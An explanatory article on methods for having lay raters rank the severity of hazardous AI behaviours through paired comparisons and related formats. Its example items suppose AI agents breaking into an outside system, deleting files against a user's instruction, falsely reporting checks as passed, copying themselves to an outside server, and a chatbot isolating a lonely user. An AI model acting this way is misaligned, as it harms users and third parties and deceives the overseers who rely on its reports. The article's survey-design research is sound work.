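# Ranking the severity of hazardous AI behaviours with lay raters: methods and validation

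## What a crowd ranking of severity measures

A crowd ranking of severity is a list of behaviours, ordered from worst to least bad, that a researcher compiles from the answers of many people. The behaviours in question here are hazardous AI behaviours: things an AI system does that cause harm or could cause it. The people are lay raters, who have no professional knowledge of AI risk. Each rater reads two short written descriptions, known as items, and picks the worse one. A pair might look like this:

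- An AI assistant deletes files that the user told it to leave alone.
- An AI assistant reports that it has run a safety test, which it never ran.

Some raters will pick the deletion because the files are gone, and others will pick the false report because the user now relies on a test that did not happen. A single answer is not very informative. Suppose the researcher adds an assistant that states the wrong dose of a medicine and one that replies in the wrong language, then puts each of the six possible pairs to 100 people. The table gives invented results, where each cell is the number of raters, out of 100, who judged the behaviour in the row worse than the one in the column.

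| | Wrong dose | Deleted files | False report | Wrong language | Win share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | – | 60 | 75 | 95 | 77% |
| Deleted files | 40 | – | 70 | 90 | 67% |
| False report | 25 | 30 | – | 85 | 47% |
| Wrong language | 5 | 10 | 15 | – | 10% |

The last column is the win share, the fraction of an item's comparisons in which raters chose it. Sorting by win share gives the order. No rater had to hold the whole list in mind or see every pair. This matters for longer lists, because *n* items make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four items and 4,950 for a hundred.

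### Where the method comes from

Psychologists first used paired comparisons for physical sensations, such as the heaviness of lifted weights. In 1927 Louis Thurstone applied the technique to crime in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. He paired each of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, with every other, and gave the 171 pairs to 266 students at the University of Chicago. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair and had to guess when two seemed equal. Thurstone supplied a sheet of definitions because some students in preliminary trials had not known all the terms.

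To turn the answers into a scale he used what he named the law of comparative judgement. It assumes that each offence has an average seriousness for the group, and that single judgements scatter around this average in a bell curve. A person who compares offence *k* with offence *a* therefore compares two scattered impressions and picks whichever is higher at that moment. The wider the true gap, the more often *k* wins, and the researcher can work back from the share of wins to the gap:

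*k* − *a* = *x* √(σ*ₖ*² + σ*ₐ*²)

Here *k* and *a* are the two averages, the σ terms are the scatter around each, and *x* is the number of standard deviations that a normal table gives for the observed share. In Thurstone's example, 90 per cent of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and 55 per cent call B worse than crime C. The table gives 1.28 for 90 per cent and 0.13 for 55 per cent, so if the scatter is equal, the gap between A and B is about ten times the gap between B and C.

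The model fitted the students' answers fairly well. It predicted that 83 per cent would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent did, though its predictions for a few other pairs were off by 8 or 9 percentage points. The students placed all four sex offences above every property offence. Rape ranked highest, just above homicide, even though 56 per cent of the students judged homicide worse in the direct comparison. This can happen because an item's place depends on its comparisons with everything else on the list. Thurstone thought that unreliable data might also explain the reversal.

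He claimed to have measured only seriousness as the students judged it, and he allowed that their judgement might be "quite wrong" by an objective standard. The same reservation applies to any crowd ranking of AI behaviours.

### Severity, likelihood, expected harm, worry and priority

*Severity* is how bad a behaviour is if it occurs. *Likelihood* is how often it occurs. *Expected harm* combines the two over a stated period. *Worry* is how much a behaviour troubles the rater. *Priority* is the order in which to address the behaviours, which also depends on things like what a remedy costs and who is responsible for acting.

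The figures in this example are also invented. Chatbots invent sources in their answers 100,000 times a year, doing 1 point of harm each time. Coding agents erase company databases 200 times a year, doing 1,000 points of harm each time. Once a year, an agent copies itself to a server outside its developer's control, doing 10,000 points of harm. Multiplying harm by frequency gives yearly totals of 100,000 points for the invented sources, 200,000 for the erased databases and 10,000 for the self-copying.

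| Question | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Copies itself | Erases database | Invents source |
| Likelihood | Invents source | Erases database | Copies itself |
| Expected harm | Erases database | Invents source | Copies itself |
| Worry | Copies itself | Invents source | Erases database |
| Priority | Erases database | Copies itself | Invents source |

Someone who uses a chatbot every day and owns no database could give the order in the worry row. A developer who can block deletions this week with a permission setting, but knows no easy fix for invented sources, could give the order in the priority row. All five orders are reasonable, and a rater who does not know which question is meant may answer any of the five.

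Real surveys show gaps as wide as these. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman had 3,000 Americans compare 100 life-threatening risks in pairs, on nine separate questions. Smoking came 1st for deaths and 68th for worry. Nuclear war came 96th for harm, 7th for worry and 21st for priority in federal spending. It ranked low for harm because Friedman asked which risk had caused more harm to Americans in the past year, and no nuclear war had taken place. It would presumably have ranked near the top if he had asked how bad a nuclear war would be. Judgements about unfairness to victims and about the government's responsibility predicted spending priorities much more strongly than judgements about harm did.

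Experts' answers diverge in the same way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th when the experts named their top three concerns, but 20th by severity. Part of the gap may come from the design, because experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but chose their concerns from the full list. "Severity" in this study is also close to expected harm as defined above, because the experts spread probabilities over five levels of harm for 2025 to 2030.

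"Risk" is an even less suitable word for the question. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) uses the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of risk, which combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences. A rater who decides which of two behaviours is "riskier" has to estimate and weigh both, and the researcher cannot separate them afterwards.

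A ranking of severity alone is useful because likelihood estimates can come from other sources and can change. Gottlieb, Hoehndorf and colleagues (2015) had a similar motive in *Ranking Adverse Drug Reactions With Crowdsourcing*. Assessments of drug risk relied on how often side effects occurred, because no public resource covered their relative severity.

### What an order leaves out

A ranking is an *ordinal scale*, which means it puts things in order without fixing the distances between them. The first table shows that these raters, taken together, judged a wrong dose to be worse than deleted files, but not how much worse, or whether the gap between first and second place equals the gap between third and fourth. Multiplying a rank by a likelihood therefore does not give expected harm. We could calculate expected harm for the three behaviours above only because the example supplied points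 of harm, which a ranking does not contain.

Thurstone's scale does have distances, but they are based on how much judges agree, which is an imperfect guide to how much two behaviours differ in severity. Nearly everyone would say that deleting eleven files is worse than deleting ten of the same files, even though the difference in harm would be slight.

A ranking also doesn't show whether a behaviour is acceptable. Raters can order ten trivial formatting errors from mildest to worst, just as they can order ten catastrophes. Friedman makes the related point that respondents could rank every risk correctly and still overestimate or underestimate all of them.

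Some researchers use only the order of severity because they distrust the available numbers. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, note that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harmful AI events, often give the same incident different severity ratings. They argue that an ordinal scale avoids unsupported assumptions about how far apart severity levels are. This is reasonable as long as nobody later treats the ranks as quantities.

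### Reliability, validity and Kendall's tau

*Reliability* is how closely a ranking would repeat with other raters or on another day. *Validity* is how well the ranking reflects what it is meant to measure. Testing either requires a measure of agreement between two rankings. A common choice is *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

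The raters in the first table ranked the behaviours in the order wrong dose, deleted files, false report, wrong language. Suppose records of actual harm give the order deleted files, wrong dose, false report, wrong language. The two orders agree on five of the six pairs and disagree only on wrong dose and deleted files, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67. Identical orders give 1, exact reversal gives −1, and unrelated orders average 0. A high value proves little with so few items, because four of the 24 possible orders of four items give 0.67 or higher, so a random order would score at least that high one time in six.

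A ranking can be reliable without being valid. Gottlieb and colleagues paid online workers to compare drug side effects and ran one batch of 14,645 pairs three times, with mostly different workers. The rankings from the three runs correlated at 0.71 (by Spearman's coefficient, another measure of agreement between orders that also runs from −1 to 1). The full ranking correlated less strongly, at 0.53, with death rates in reports to the US drug regulator. Breast and thyroid cancer ranked among the most severe one per cent of side effects, though fewer than 10 per cent of the reports that mentioned them recorded a death. Idiopathic pneumonia syndrome, a lung condition, ranked near the middle, though its death rate was 84 per cent. Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that the word "cancer" led workers to rate side effects as more severe regardless of survival rates, but the reports may also be biased,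 and they could not separate the two causes. Repeating the comparisons exposes only errors that differ between raters, so it would not reveal a bias caused by the word "cancer" if new raters made the same mistake.

Death rates are only one measure of severity. A side effect can blind or disable without killing, so a ranking that matched mortality perfectly would be suspicious. A test of validity has to start by specifying what the ranking should match, and nobody appears to have checked a lay ranking of AI behaviours against recorded harm.

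If the aim is to measure what a public considers serious, low agreement over time can reflect a real change in the public's views, which should not be counted as unreliability. Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave Thurstone's 171 pairs to 260 college students about seventy years after the original study. The two sets of scale values correlated at 0.51, which Stone calls a remarkable similarity, though a stricter reader would call it moderate. The clearest outlier was bootlegging, which the students living under Prohibition had judged far more serious.

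### Why ask lay people, and the main doubt

Lay judgements are cheap. Gottlieb and colleagues ranked 2,929 side effects using 126,512 comparisons from 2,589 workers, which they bought for US$6,300, or about five cents each. Collecting many judgements helps because individual errors tend to cancel when raters judge independently. In Friedman's survey, each risk received about 400 judgements per question, enough to estimate a win share near one half to within about five percentage points if the judgements are independent. The median respondent took 12.6 minutes to complete all 60 comparisons.

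The public also bears much of the harm. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated AI users and other affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks. Vei and colleagues object that most risk frameworks reflect the viewpoint of the companies that build or deploy AI and overlook the people who live with the results. If severity depends partly on what people value, those affected have a claim to be heard on it.

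Experts are also few, and they may share blind spots because they have similar training or the same employers. Saeri and colleagues disclose that some of their panel may hold positions in organisations with an interest in AI development or governance. Lay people can notice what specialists leave out. For example, the Citizens Foundation (2023) reports that participants wrote all five of the top statements in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, a 2023 public ranking of AI concerns.

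The main doubt is whether lay raters understand the behaviours they rank. Li and colleagues gave 960 US participants scenarios about a fictional chatbot, covering 12 kinds of failure. Participants widely recognised failures that show in the output, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of failures that start earlier, in design and release decisions, such as a developer's improper collection of data. The study tested awareness and did not ask for a severity ranking, but it suggests that a behaviour may rank low because raters miss its harm. Researchers may then mistake the low rank for a considered view that the behaviour is mild.

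A forced choice makes such ignorance hard to detect, because a guess looks the same as a judgement. If raters guess at random about an item, its win share moves towards one half. If they all misread a term in the same way, they agree with one another, and the ranking looks better founded than it is. Definitions help, as they did for Thurstone's students, and Gottlieb and colleagues gave their workers links to look up unfamiliar terms. Ninety per cent of those workers answered every control question correctly, but these questions paired a plainly severe side effect with a plainly mild one. They therefore identified careless workers but did not test how well the careful ones understood the harder pairs.

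## Writing the behaviours and the question

Two equally careful researchers can get different rankings of the same behaviours if they describe the behaviours differently or ask a different question, and no later calculation can correct for this. Raters who read "the AI lied about its tests" are judging a different item from raters who read "the AI reported tests that it never ran", even if the researcher meant both to describe the same event.

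Take three behaviours of an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by running commands on a computer:

- A: an agent breaks into an outside company's system during a test.
- B: an agent deletes a user's files after the user told it not to.
- C: an agent falsely reports that its checks passed.

These labels are for the researcher and are too vague to show to raters without further decisions about what each one includes. For example, C covers both an agent that ran its checks and hid a failure and an agent that never ran them.

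### What an item contains

Health researchers have the most practice at writing such descriptions for lay people. They use pairwise comparisons to derive a weight for each state of ill health, which lets them add up the burden of different diseases. In *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) showed adults in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden descriptions of two people in different health states and asked which person was healthier. Of the 255 states, 43 were new. The team described each new state in no more than 70 words of non-clinical language, covering the main symptoms and their effect on daily functioning. Disease experts checked that each description matched the usual form of the condition. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* (2025), which uses weights from these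 and other surveys, gives a limit of 35 words.

Haagsma and colleagues also rewrote 33 older descriptions that were inconsistent or incomplete. The old description of spinal cord injury, for instance, left out incontinence. They kept both versions in the survey to compare them. A researcher who doubts the wording of an AI item can likewise enter both wordings as separate items and check whether they rank close together.

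Each AI item should describe one behaviour. If an item says that an agent broke into a system and then hid the evidence, the researcher cannot tell which act the raters objected to. Items should also match in length and detail, since raters may well pick a longer or more vivid item because it is easier to picture. They should use everyday words instead of technical terms, and avoid words that already contain a verdict, such as "rogue" or "dangerous". "Lied" is borderline because it implies an intention to deceive, which the researcher often cannot establish. The wording "reported that its checks passed, though it never ran them" states only what happened.

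Finally, each item needs to state what the system could reach, what happened, and whether anyone could undo it. It is a nuisance when an agent deletes a file from a folder with daily backups, but far more serious when it deletes the only copy of a company's accounts. Raters will assume one of these cases if the item does not say which applies.

### The act alone, or the act and its consequence

The researcher must also decide whether to say what the behaviour led to. Here are the three examples with and without the outcome. Every text in the second column has 15 words, and every text in the third has 47.

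| | Act alone | Act and consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A | During a test, an AI agent breaks into the computer system of an outside company. | A company is testing how well an AI agent finds security flaws. The agent can use the internet. It breaks into another company's system, which is not part of the test, and copies the home addresses of 200 customers. The testers delete the copies the next day. |
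| B | An AI agent deletes a user's files after the user has told it not to. | A user asks an AI agent to free up space on a computer. The agent can delete any file. The user tells it to leave one folder alone. It deletes that folder anyway, with 200 family photos inside. The user has no copies and cannot recover them. |
| C | An AI agent reports that its checks passed, when in fact it never ran them. | A shop owner asks an AI agent to update the shop's payment software. The agent can change the live software. It reports that its checks passed, though it never ran them. The new version charges 200 customers twice. The shop owner refunds them all within a week. |

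When a description gives only the act, raters have to imagine the outcome. If an AI deletes a file, one rater will picture a duplicate and another a year's work. The resulting ranking reflects both how wrong raters find the act itself and what outcomes they think it usually has, so it still includes some judgement of likelihood. Such descriptions suit a researcher who wants to know which kinds of behaviour people consider grave.

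When a description states the consequence, every rater judges the same outcome, and the order measures the severity of particular events. That makes the order easier to compare with records of real harm, but each behaviour's place then depends on the consequence the researcher chose. If the 200 family photos were 200 old receipts, B would probably rank lower, although the agent would have done the same thing.

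A large crime survey shows how much the stated outcome can affect severity ratings. For *The National Survey of Crime Severity* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 1985), 60,000 Americans scored the seriousness of crimes in 1977 against a bicycle theft set at 10. The 204 items included several versions of one bombing of a public building, which scored 72.1 on the final scale when it killed 20 people, 43.9 when it killed one, 33.0 when it injured one and 24.5 when it hurt nobody. The act itself still mattered considerably, since the bombing that hurt nobody scored higher than a robbery in which the robber took $1,000 and shot the victim, who needed hospital treatment (21.0).

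The bomb that injured 20 people scored 30.5, which looks out of place because the bomb that injured one person scored higher. According to the survey report, each person rated only 25 items, so those who scored the 20 injuries may never have seen the single injury. A pairwise survey can show the two versions side by side, which makes such a reversal less likely.

Harms can lead to further harms, so the writer of an item has to decide how many to include. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database that rates severity separately for direct harm, indirect harm that follows from it, and harm inferred from the incident information. In C, the double charges are direct and any loss of trust in the shop is indirect. It is safer to state only direct harm in every item, because each further link is more of a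 guess. A researcher who plans to check the order against incident records should state the kind of harm that those records rate.

The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts is a useful source of concrete terms because it describes each level by injuries, money lost, people affected and whether the damage is reversible. Its second level, "minor", includes severe injuries without loss of life, financial losses from $10,000 to $1 million, and breaches of identifiable data affecting up to 1,000 people. Item writers can use these quantities but should leave out the label, which would give raters the answer. The scale also treats a severe injury and a $10,000 loss as equally bad, and a lay ranking may well show that the public disagrees.

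Both versions are worth running if the budget allows, but in separate lists, because raters given a mixed list would have to weigh a known outcome against an imagined one.

### Repairing a bad item

Suppose a colleague proposes this item: "A misaligned AI maliciously exfiltrates sensitive data and hides the evidence, potentially causing catastrophic harm." The item needs five changes to be usable.

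1. Keep one behaviour. Taking data and hiding the evidence are separate acts, so the second becomes its own item. This leaves "A misaligned AI maliciously exfiltrates sensitive data, potentially causing catastrophic harm."
2. Delete the verdicts. "Misaligned", "maliciously" and "catastrophic" tell the rater what to think. The item is now "An AI exfiltrates sensitive data, potentially causing harm."
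3. Use plain, specific words. "Exfiltrates" means that the system sends data out without permission, and "sensitive data" could be anything from a salary to a diagnosis. "An AI agent sends patients' medical records to an outside company without permission, potentially causing harm."
4. Add the setting. The rater needs to know why the agent had the records at all. "A clinic uses an AI agent to book appointments. The agent can open patient files and use the internet. Nobody asks it to share anything. It sends patients' medical records to an outside company, potentially causing harm."
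5. Replace "potentially" with an outcome, and match the length of the other items.

The result also has 47 words: "A clinic uses an AI agent to book appointments. The agent can open patient files and use the internet. Nobody asks it to share anything. It sends the medical records of 200 patients to an outside company. The company deletes them the next day without reading them."

The finished item sounds much milder than the original, partly because of the outcome chosen in the last step. A version in which the company published the records would be just as legitimate. The rest of the difference comes from removing words that made the event sound terrible without describing it.

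### Wording the question

A single rater can give three different answers about A, B and C without contradicting herself, because severity, worry and priority are different judgements. When asked about severity ("Which is worse if it happens?"), she picks A because the break-in exposed 200 people who had nothing to do with the test. When asked about worry ("Which worries you more?"), she picks B because she lets an agent tidy her own computer and has no customers whose addresses it could copy. When asked about priority ("Which should be dealt with first?"), she picks C because developers cannot fix anything else while their agents misreport their own checks.

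Only the first question suits a ranking of severity, and it needs the phrase "if it happens". A rater who sees only "Which is worse?" may judge an event less severe because she thinks it will never occur. Haagsma and colleagues removed a similar ambiguity by fixing how long each health state lasts. They asked some raters to assume it lasts for the rest of the person's life and others to assume one week. For AI behaviours, the question can fix the number of occurrences instead, as in "Suppose each of these happens once."

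The word "worse" also doesn't specify whose point of view counts. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, recruited 637 people to rate about 50 AI-generated images each from a set of 1,000. On a five-point scale from 0 to 4, raters scored how harmful or offensive they found each image themselves and how harmful or offensive "any other people" would find it. About 79 per cent gave higher average scores for other people, 11 per cent gave lower ones, and 10 per cent gave the same. Most of the differences were small, and only a quarter of the raters averaged more than half a point higher for other people.

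Wang and colleagues call the two scores "harm-to-self" and "harm-to-others", but the second question asks raters to predict a reaction rather than judge the damage an image does to other people. The word "any" may also have led some raters to imagine the most easily upset person they could think of. Because raters scored images one at a time, a uniform rise in the scores would not change the order of the images, but the gap between the two scores varied across groups. It averaged 0.34 points among White raters and 0.14 among Black raters, and 0.36 among men and 0.22 among women. If a question does not specify whose point of view to take, differences between groups could therefore come from how they read it. The wording "Suppose each of these happens once. Considering everyone it affects, which is worse?" specifies both how often each behaviour happens and whose harm to count.

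The raters' written comments show that many also judged the request typed to produce the image, although they had been told to rate the image. Some took a badly drawn face as a sign of pain. Raters of AI behaviours may likewise react to what the user asked for, so the people in A, B and C make ordinary requests. Raters would put some of the blame on a user who had asked for something shady.

### What raters may be weighing

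Even a clear question leaves raters to decide what makes one event worse than another. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) studied how people make this judgement in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*. They interviewed 52 people, 40 of them experts, mostly in content moderation, and 12 ordinary social media users. Each participant sorted 20 cards, with categories such as "Hate Speech" and "Animal Abuse", from most to least severe and explained their choices aloud. The researchers used these explanations to identify four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that raise or lower severity. The table applies the dimensions to the three AI examples and includes the number of participants who raised each dimension, where the paper reports it.

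| Dimension | What participants considered | How it could enter the AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Who causes the harm, who suffers it and who witnesses it | The customers in A never dealt with the agent |
| Intent (31) | Whether the person responsible meant harm | Some raters will think that the agent in C set out to deceive |
| Agency (34) | Whether those harmed had a choice | The user in B chose to give the agent access |
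| Experience (22) | The rater's own life | Someone who has lost family photos may always pick B |
| Scale (26) | How many people suffer, or how many attack | A and C affect 200 people, B perhaps one household |
| Urgency (22) | How quickly someone must respond | The shop in C is still overcharging until someone notices |
| Vulnerability (22) | Whether the victims can protect themselves | None of the texts mentions a child or a patient |
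| Sphere (14) | Whether the harm happens in public or in private | All three happen out of public view |

Participants also thought images and video did more harm than text. The researchers describe this factor at length but don't include it in their eight dimensions. Participants disagreed about one dimension, sphere, with some thinking public harm was worse and others thinking private harm was.

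A single word can change how severely raters rank an item. Most participants ranked direct harm to children above coordinated attacks on many adults, so an item that mentions a child may rise for that reason alone. Intent is harder to control. Participants tended to excuse people who meant well when the outcome was mild, but tended to look at the impact when it was serious. Nobody can say with confidence what an AI agent intends, so raters will infer intent from the verbs. Wording also can't remove the influence of a rater's own history. One participant, a former deputy sheriff who associated pornography with violence, ranked pornography as the most severe category, while nobody else ranked it as highly severe.

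Participants did not treat common content as more severe because it was common, which is encouraging for measuring severity separately from likelihood. They ranked spam below child exploitation, though spam is far more common. Legality did not affect their judgements either, even among those with legal training. However, they had an interviewer to clarify the cards and time to think aloud, and most of them handled harmful content for a living. Lay raters who click through dozens of pairs may be worse at setting frequency and legality aside. The framework also comes from work on online content, so its application to AI agents is a reasonable guess that still needs testing.

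### The Collective Intelligence Project's exercise

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a US nonprofit, ran the best-known attempt to have the public rank AI concerns by comparing them in pairs. OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", meaning that it agreed to join a discussion with participants and respond to the results. The organisers recruited 1,000 people who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks, participants saw statements two at a time. Each statement completed the phrase "I want to make sure…", which referred to the public's safety from AI, and participants voted for the ending they preferred. They could also submit new statements. After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and proposals they could not act on, the pool held 136 statements, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants.

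The exercise ranked statements by a "Priority Score", which the Collective Intelligence Project describes as the ratio of wins to losses. The scores ran from 20 to 67, so they cannot be literal ratios: every win is another statement's loss, and the least popular statement cannot have won 20 times as often as it lost. They are presumably percentages, in which case the top statement won about two votes in three. That makes the score close to a win share, which can mislead when items face opponents of unequal strength. These were the top and bottom five, in shortened form:

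| Score | "I want to make sure…" |
|---|---|
| 67 | People fully understand AI; overreliance on what they don't understand is a huge concern |
| 66 | There is enough regulation to make AI a positive for society |
| 64 | There are controls to check facts, detect hate speech and violence, and refuse harmful questions |
| 64 | People use AI to help and not to hurt |
| 63 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and those with access to its development are transparent |
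| 37 | People do not get too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners |
| 37 | The model "does just repeat what the person using it will agree with" |
| 35 | AI models are dangerous and need regulation like that for nuclear weapons |
| 33 | AI models are free to speak as they wish, as people are |
| 20 | Developers drop regulations and disclaimers and let AI run wild |

This is a poor ranking of severity because the organisers asked people what they want to ensure, which is a question about priorities. Attachment to chatbots scored 37, but we can't tell from the votes whether people thought it was mild, rare, or nobody else's business.

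The list also mixes risks with remedies. The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. Four of these concern ways of handling risk, and three of the four (oversight, understanding and governance) ranked highest. Remedies have no severity to rate, and they have an advantage over risks in a vote, because someone who fears both fraud and job losses can reasonably choose oversight over either one, hoping it will help with both. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people care more about good governance than about specific risks. That may be true, but the format would favour this result even if it weren't.

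Several statements have more than one part. The third contains at least four separate demands, and the top one calls for public understanding and warns against overreliance. The organisers read the top statement mainly as a vote against overreliance and recommended that companies build tests for it, but some voters may only have wanted better public education about AI. The participants who later met OpenAI talked about overreliance at length, which gives the organisers' reading some support, though six volunteers may not represent the other voters.

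Small differences in wording may have had a large effect on how statements ranked. One about models "used to spread misinformation" came 8th, and one about models "used for disinformation" came 35th. "Disinformation" implies a deliberate campaign, but probably few voters drew the distinction. The statement about repeating what the user agrees with seems to be missing a "not". If voters saw it as printed, they were deciding whether to make sure that AI flatters people, and its low score means that they opposed flattery, not that they were unconcerned about it.

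The organisers wanted to find out which risks the public would like developers to measure and reduce, and how, so that they could decide what to build tests for. Asking about priorities and including remedies in the list suited that purpose. Their software, All Our Ideas, was also made for choosing among proposals. *Wiki surveys* (2012), which describes the method, gives the example of New York City's government. It started with 25 ideas for "a greener, greater New York City", asked residents which of two was better, and in about four months collected 31,893 votes and 464 further ideas from 1,436 people. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) cautions that paired choices are less suitable when people could give the options equal weight and can have both. Someone who wants both oversight and fact-checking, for example, cannot show this when forced to choose between them.

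The exercise gives fairly good evidence that Americans in mid-2023 rejected a hands-off approach to AI. The category of statements against heavy regulation came last by a wide margin, and the two lowest-ranked statements were both calls for fewer limits on AI. Voters also gave little support to the comparison with nuclear weapons, so they were not simply voting for whatever sounded strictest.

A researcher could still use such statements in a severity ranking after rewriting them as behaviours. The one about attachment describes the user's state rather than an act by the AI. It could be rewritten as "A chatbot tells a lonely user to stop seeing his friends", which a rater can compare with A, B or C.

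## Collecting the comparisons

After settling the items and the question, the researcher has to decide what each rater does with the items, how many answers to collect, and which items to show together. For example, a list might contain 24 behaviours, each with a 47-word description like those for A, B and C.

### Four ways to ask

A rater can score the items one at a time, say which of two is worse, pick the worst and the mildest of about four (*best–worst scaling*), or put the whole list in order (*full ranking*). The reading times below assume 240 words a minute, an ordinary adult pace.

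| Format | What one answer gives | Reading per answer | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | A place on the scale | 12 seconds | Raters use the scale differently, and many items tie |
| Pairwise comparison | The order of one pair | 24 seconds | Raters guess when two items seem equal |
| Best–worst, four items | The order of five pairs | 47 seconds | Raters skim, and the middle two stay unordered |
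| Full ranking, 24 items | The order of all 276 pairs | Nearly 5 minutes, if one reading is enough | Raters order the middle of the list carelessly |

*WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), which used best–worst scaling to grade emotion in tweets, explains how one response to a set of four items orders five of the six pairs. If a rater names item 1 the worst and item 4 the mildest, then item 1 is worse than the other three, and items 2 and 3 are both worse than item 4, which leaves only the order of 2 and 3 unknown. The paper puts the number of different sets needed at twice the number of items, which would be 48 here.

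Fifteen sets of four take as long to read as 30 pairs, but they let a rater order 75 pairs instead of 30. A rater who scores all 24 items on a five-point scale reads for under five minutes and orders up to 230 of the 276 pairs, with the rest tied. However, these counts assume that every ordering is correct, and one careless score distorts an item's place against all the others.

Full ranking requires the most work from raters. The 24 items have about 6 × 10²³ possible orders, and one comparison can at best halve the number that remain, so a rater who sorts by comparing two items at a time needs about 80 comparisons. Scheuerman and colleagues had people sort 20 cards, but those cards had short category names and an interviewer was beside each person. An online rater would have to sort 24 paragraphs without an interviewer.

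Ratings can show whether people find a behaviour acceptable, which a ranking cannot. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather, and the example for 100 was one about child trafficking. But a rater can avoid hard choices by scoring everything near the top. Friedman chose paired comparisons partly because they force such choices. He concedes that they reveal little about any one person's views, since each respondent sees only a small part of the list.

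### Experiments that compare the formats

A person's scores can always be sorted into an order, but *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that scores contain all the information in comparisons, and more, only if both kinds of answer suffer from the same errors. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each experiment had 100 participants, who either gave numbers or chose between two items. The researchers then turned the numbers into orders and counted the errors.

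| Task | Error, pairs | Error, scores | Median time, pairs | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
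| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Pairs did better on every line, but the largest gains came in tasks with a correct answer that is hard to put a number on. The tagline and search result tasks are more like judging severity because they have no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between participants. Pairs reduced that disagreement by only 2 and 5 percentage points. Showing the items in pairs presumably also cut the number of answers, which would explain some of the time saved.

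Shah and colleagues also work out when pairs give a better final estimate than direct scores. With direct scores, the average squared error per item is *d*σ²/*n*, where *d* is the number of items, *n* the number of answers and σ² the variance of the noise in one answer. For pairs, they prove only upper and lower limits on the error, which are far apart but depend on *d* and *n* in the same way. Adding items or answers therefore affects both formats alike, so the choice depends on how noisy a single answer is. They advise piloting both formats on questions with known answers. Severity questions have no known answers, but researchers can at least ask raters the same question twice in a pilot and count how often they change their minds.

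In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had online workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were, once with best–worst scaling and once with a nine-point rating scale. They repeatedly split the roughly 64,000 answers in each format in half and compared the two resulting orders. The halves correlated at 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. The gap was much wider for difficult items such as positive phrases that contain a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. Workers who rated the same term twice changed their score 37 per cent of the time.

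In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study, best–worst scaling matched the full set of ratings with only 30 per cent as many answers. They did not measure time, but each best–worst answer involved four terms, so raters had 1.2 times as much to read overall. The extra reading matters a good deal with 47-word descriptions, but hardly at all with single words or with the praise from language models that *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) graded by intensity using 718 sets of four sentences.

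Another experiment shows how much longer pairs can take than ratings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings in both formats. Agreement between experts, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 with pairs and 0.697 with ratings. Ratings did worse partly because experts used the scale differently. Their average scores ran from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and some gave a 1 or a 5 10 per cent of the time while others did so 81 per cent of the time. But the pairs took about 108 hours and the ratings about 7. The order from one expert's pairs correlated at 0.860 with the order from all five experts on the panel. Ratings from three experts reached 0.910 against their own panel's order and took about a fifth of the time. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because three experts overlap more with a panel of five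 than one does. Even so, a researcher with a fixed number of hours could reasonably have preferred ratings.

By contrast, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgmentBench* that comparing documents was faster than scoring them. Their 51 lawyers judged legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 for filling in a detailed score sheet. Comparisons favoured the document intended to be better 66.9 per cent of the time, against 54.2 per cent for the score sheets. But the better documents were usually longer. When the researchers reversed which document was longer, they estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference above chance went with length. The lawyers may therefore have been faster partly because they used length as a shortcut, which is a further reason to give all items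 the same number of words.

Comparisons may not save time when the judgements are short. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that comparisons were not significantly faster than direct ratings, which took about ten seconds each, much of it spent reading. However, raters agreed more when making comparisons.

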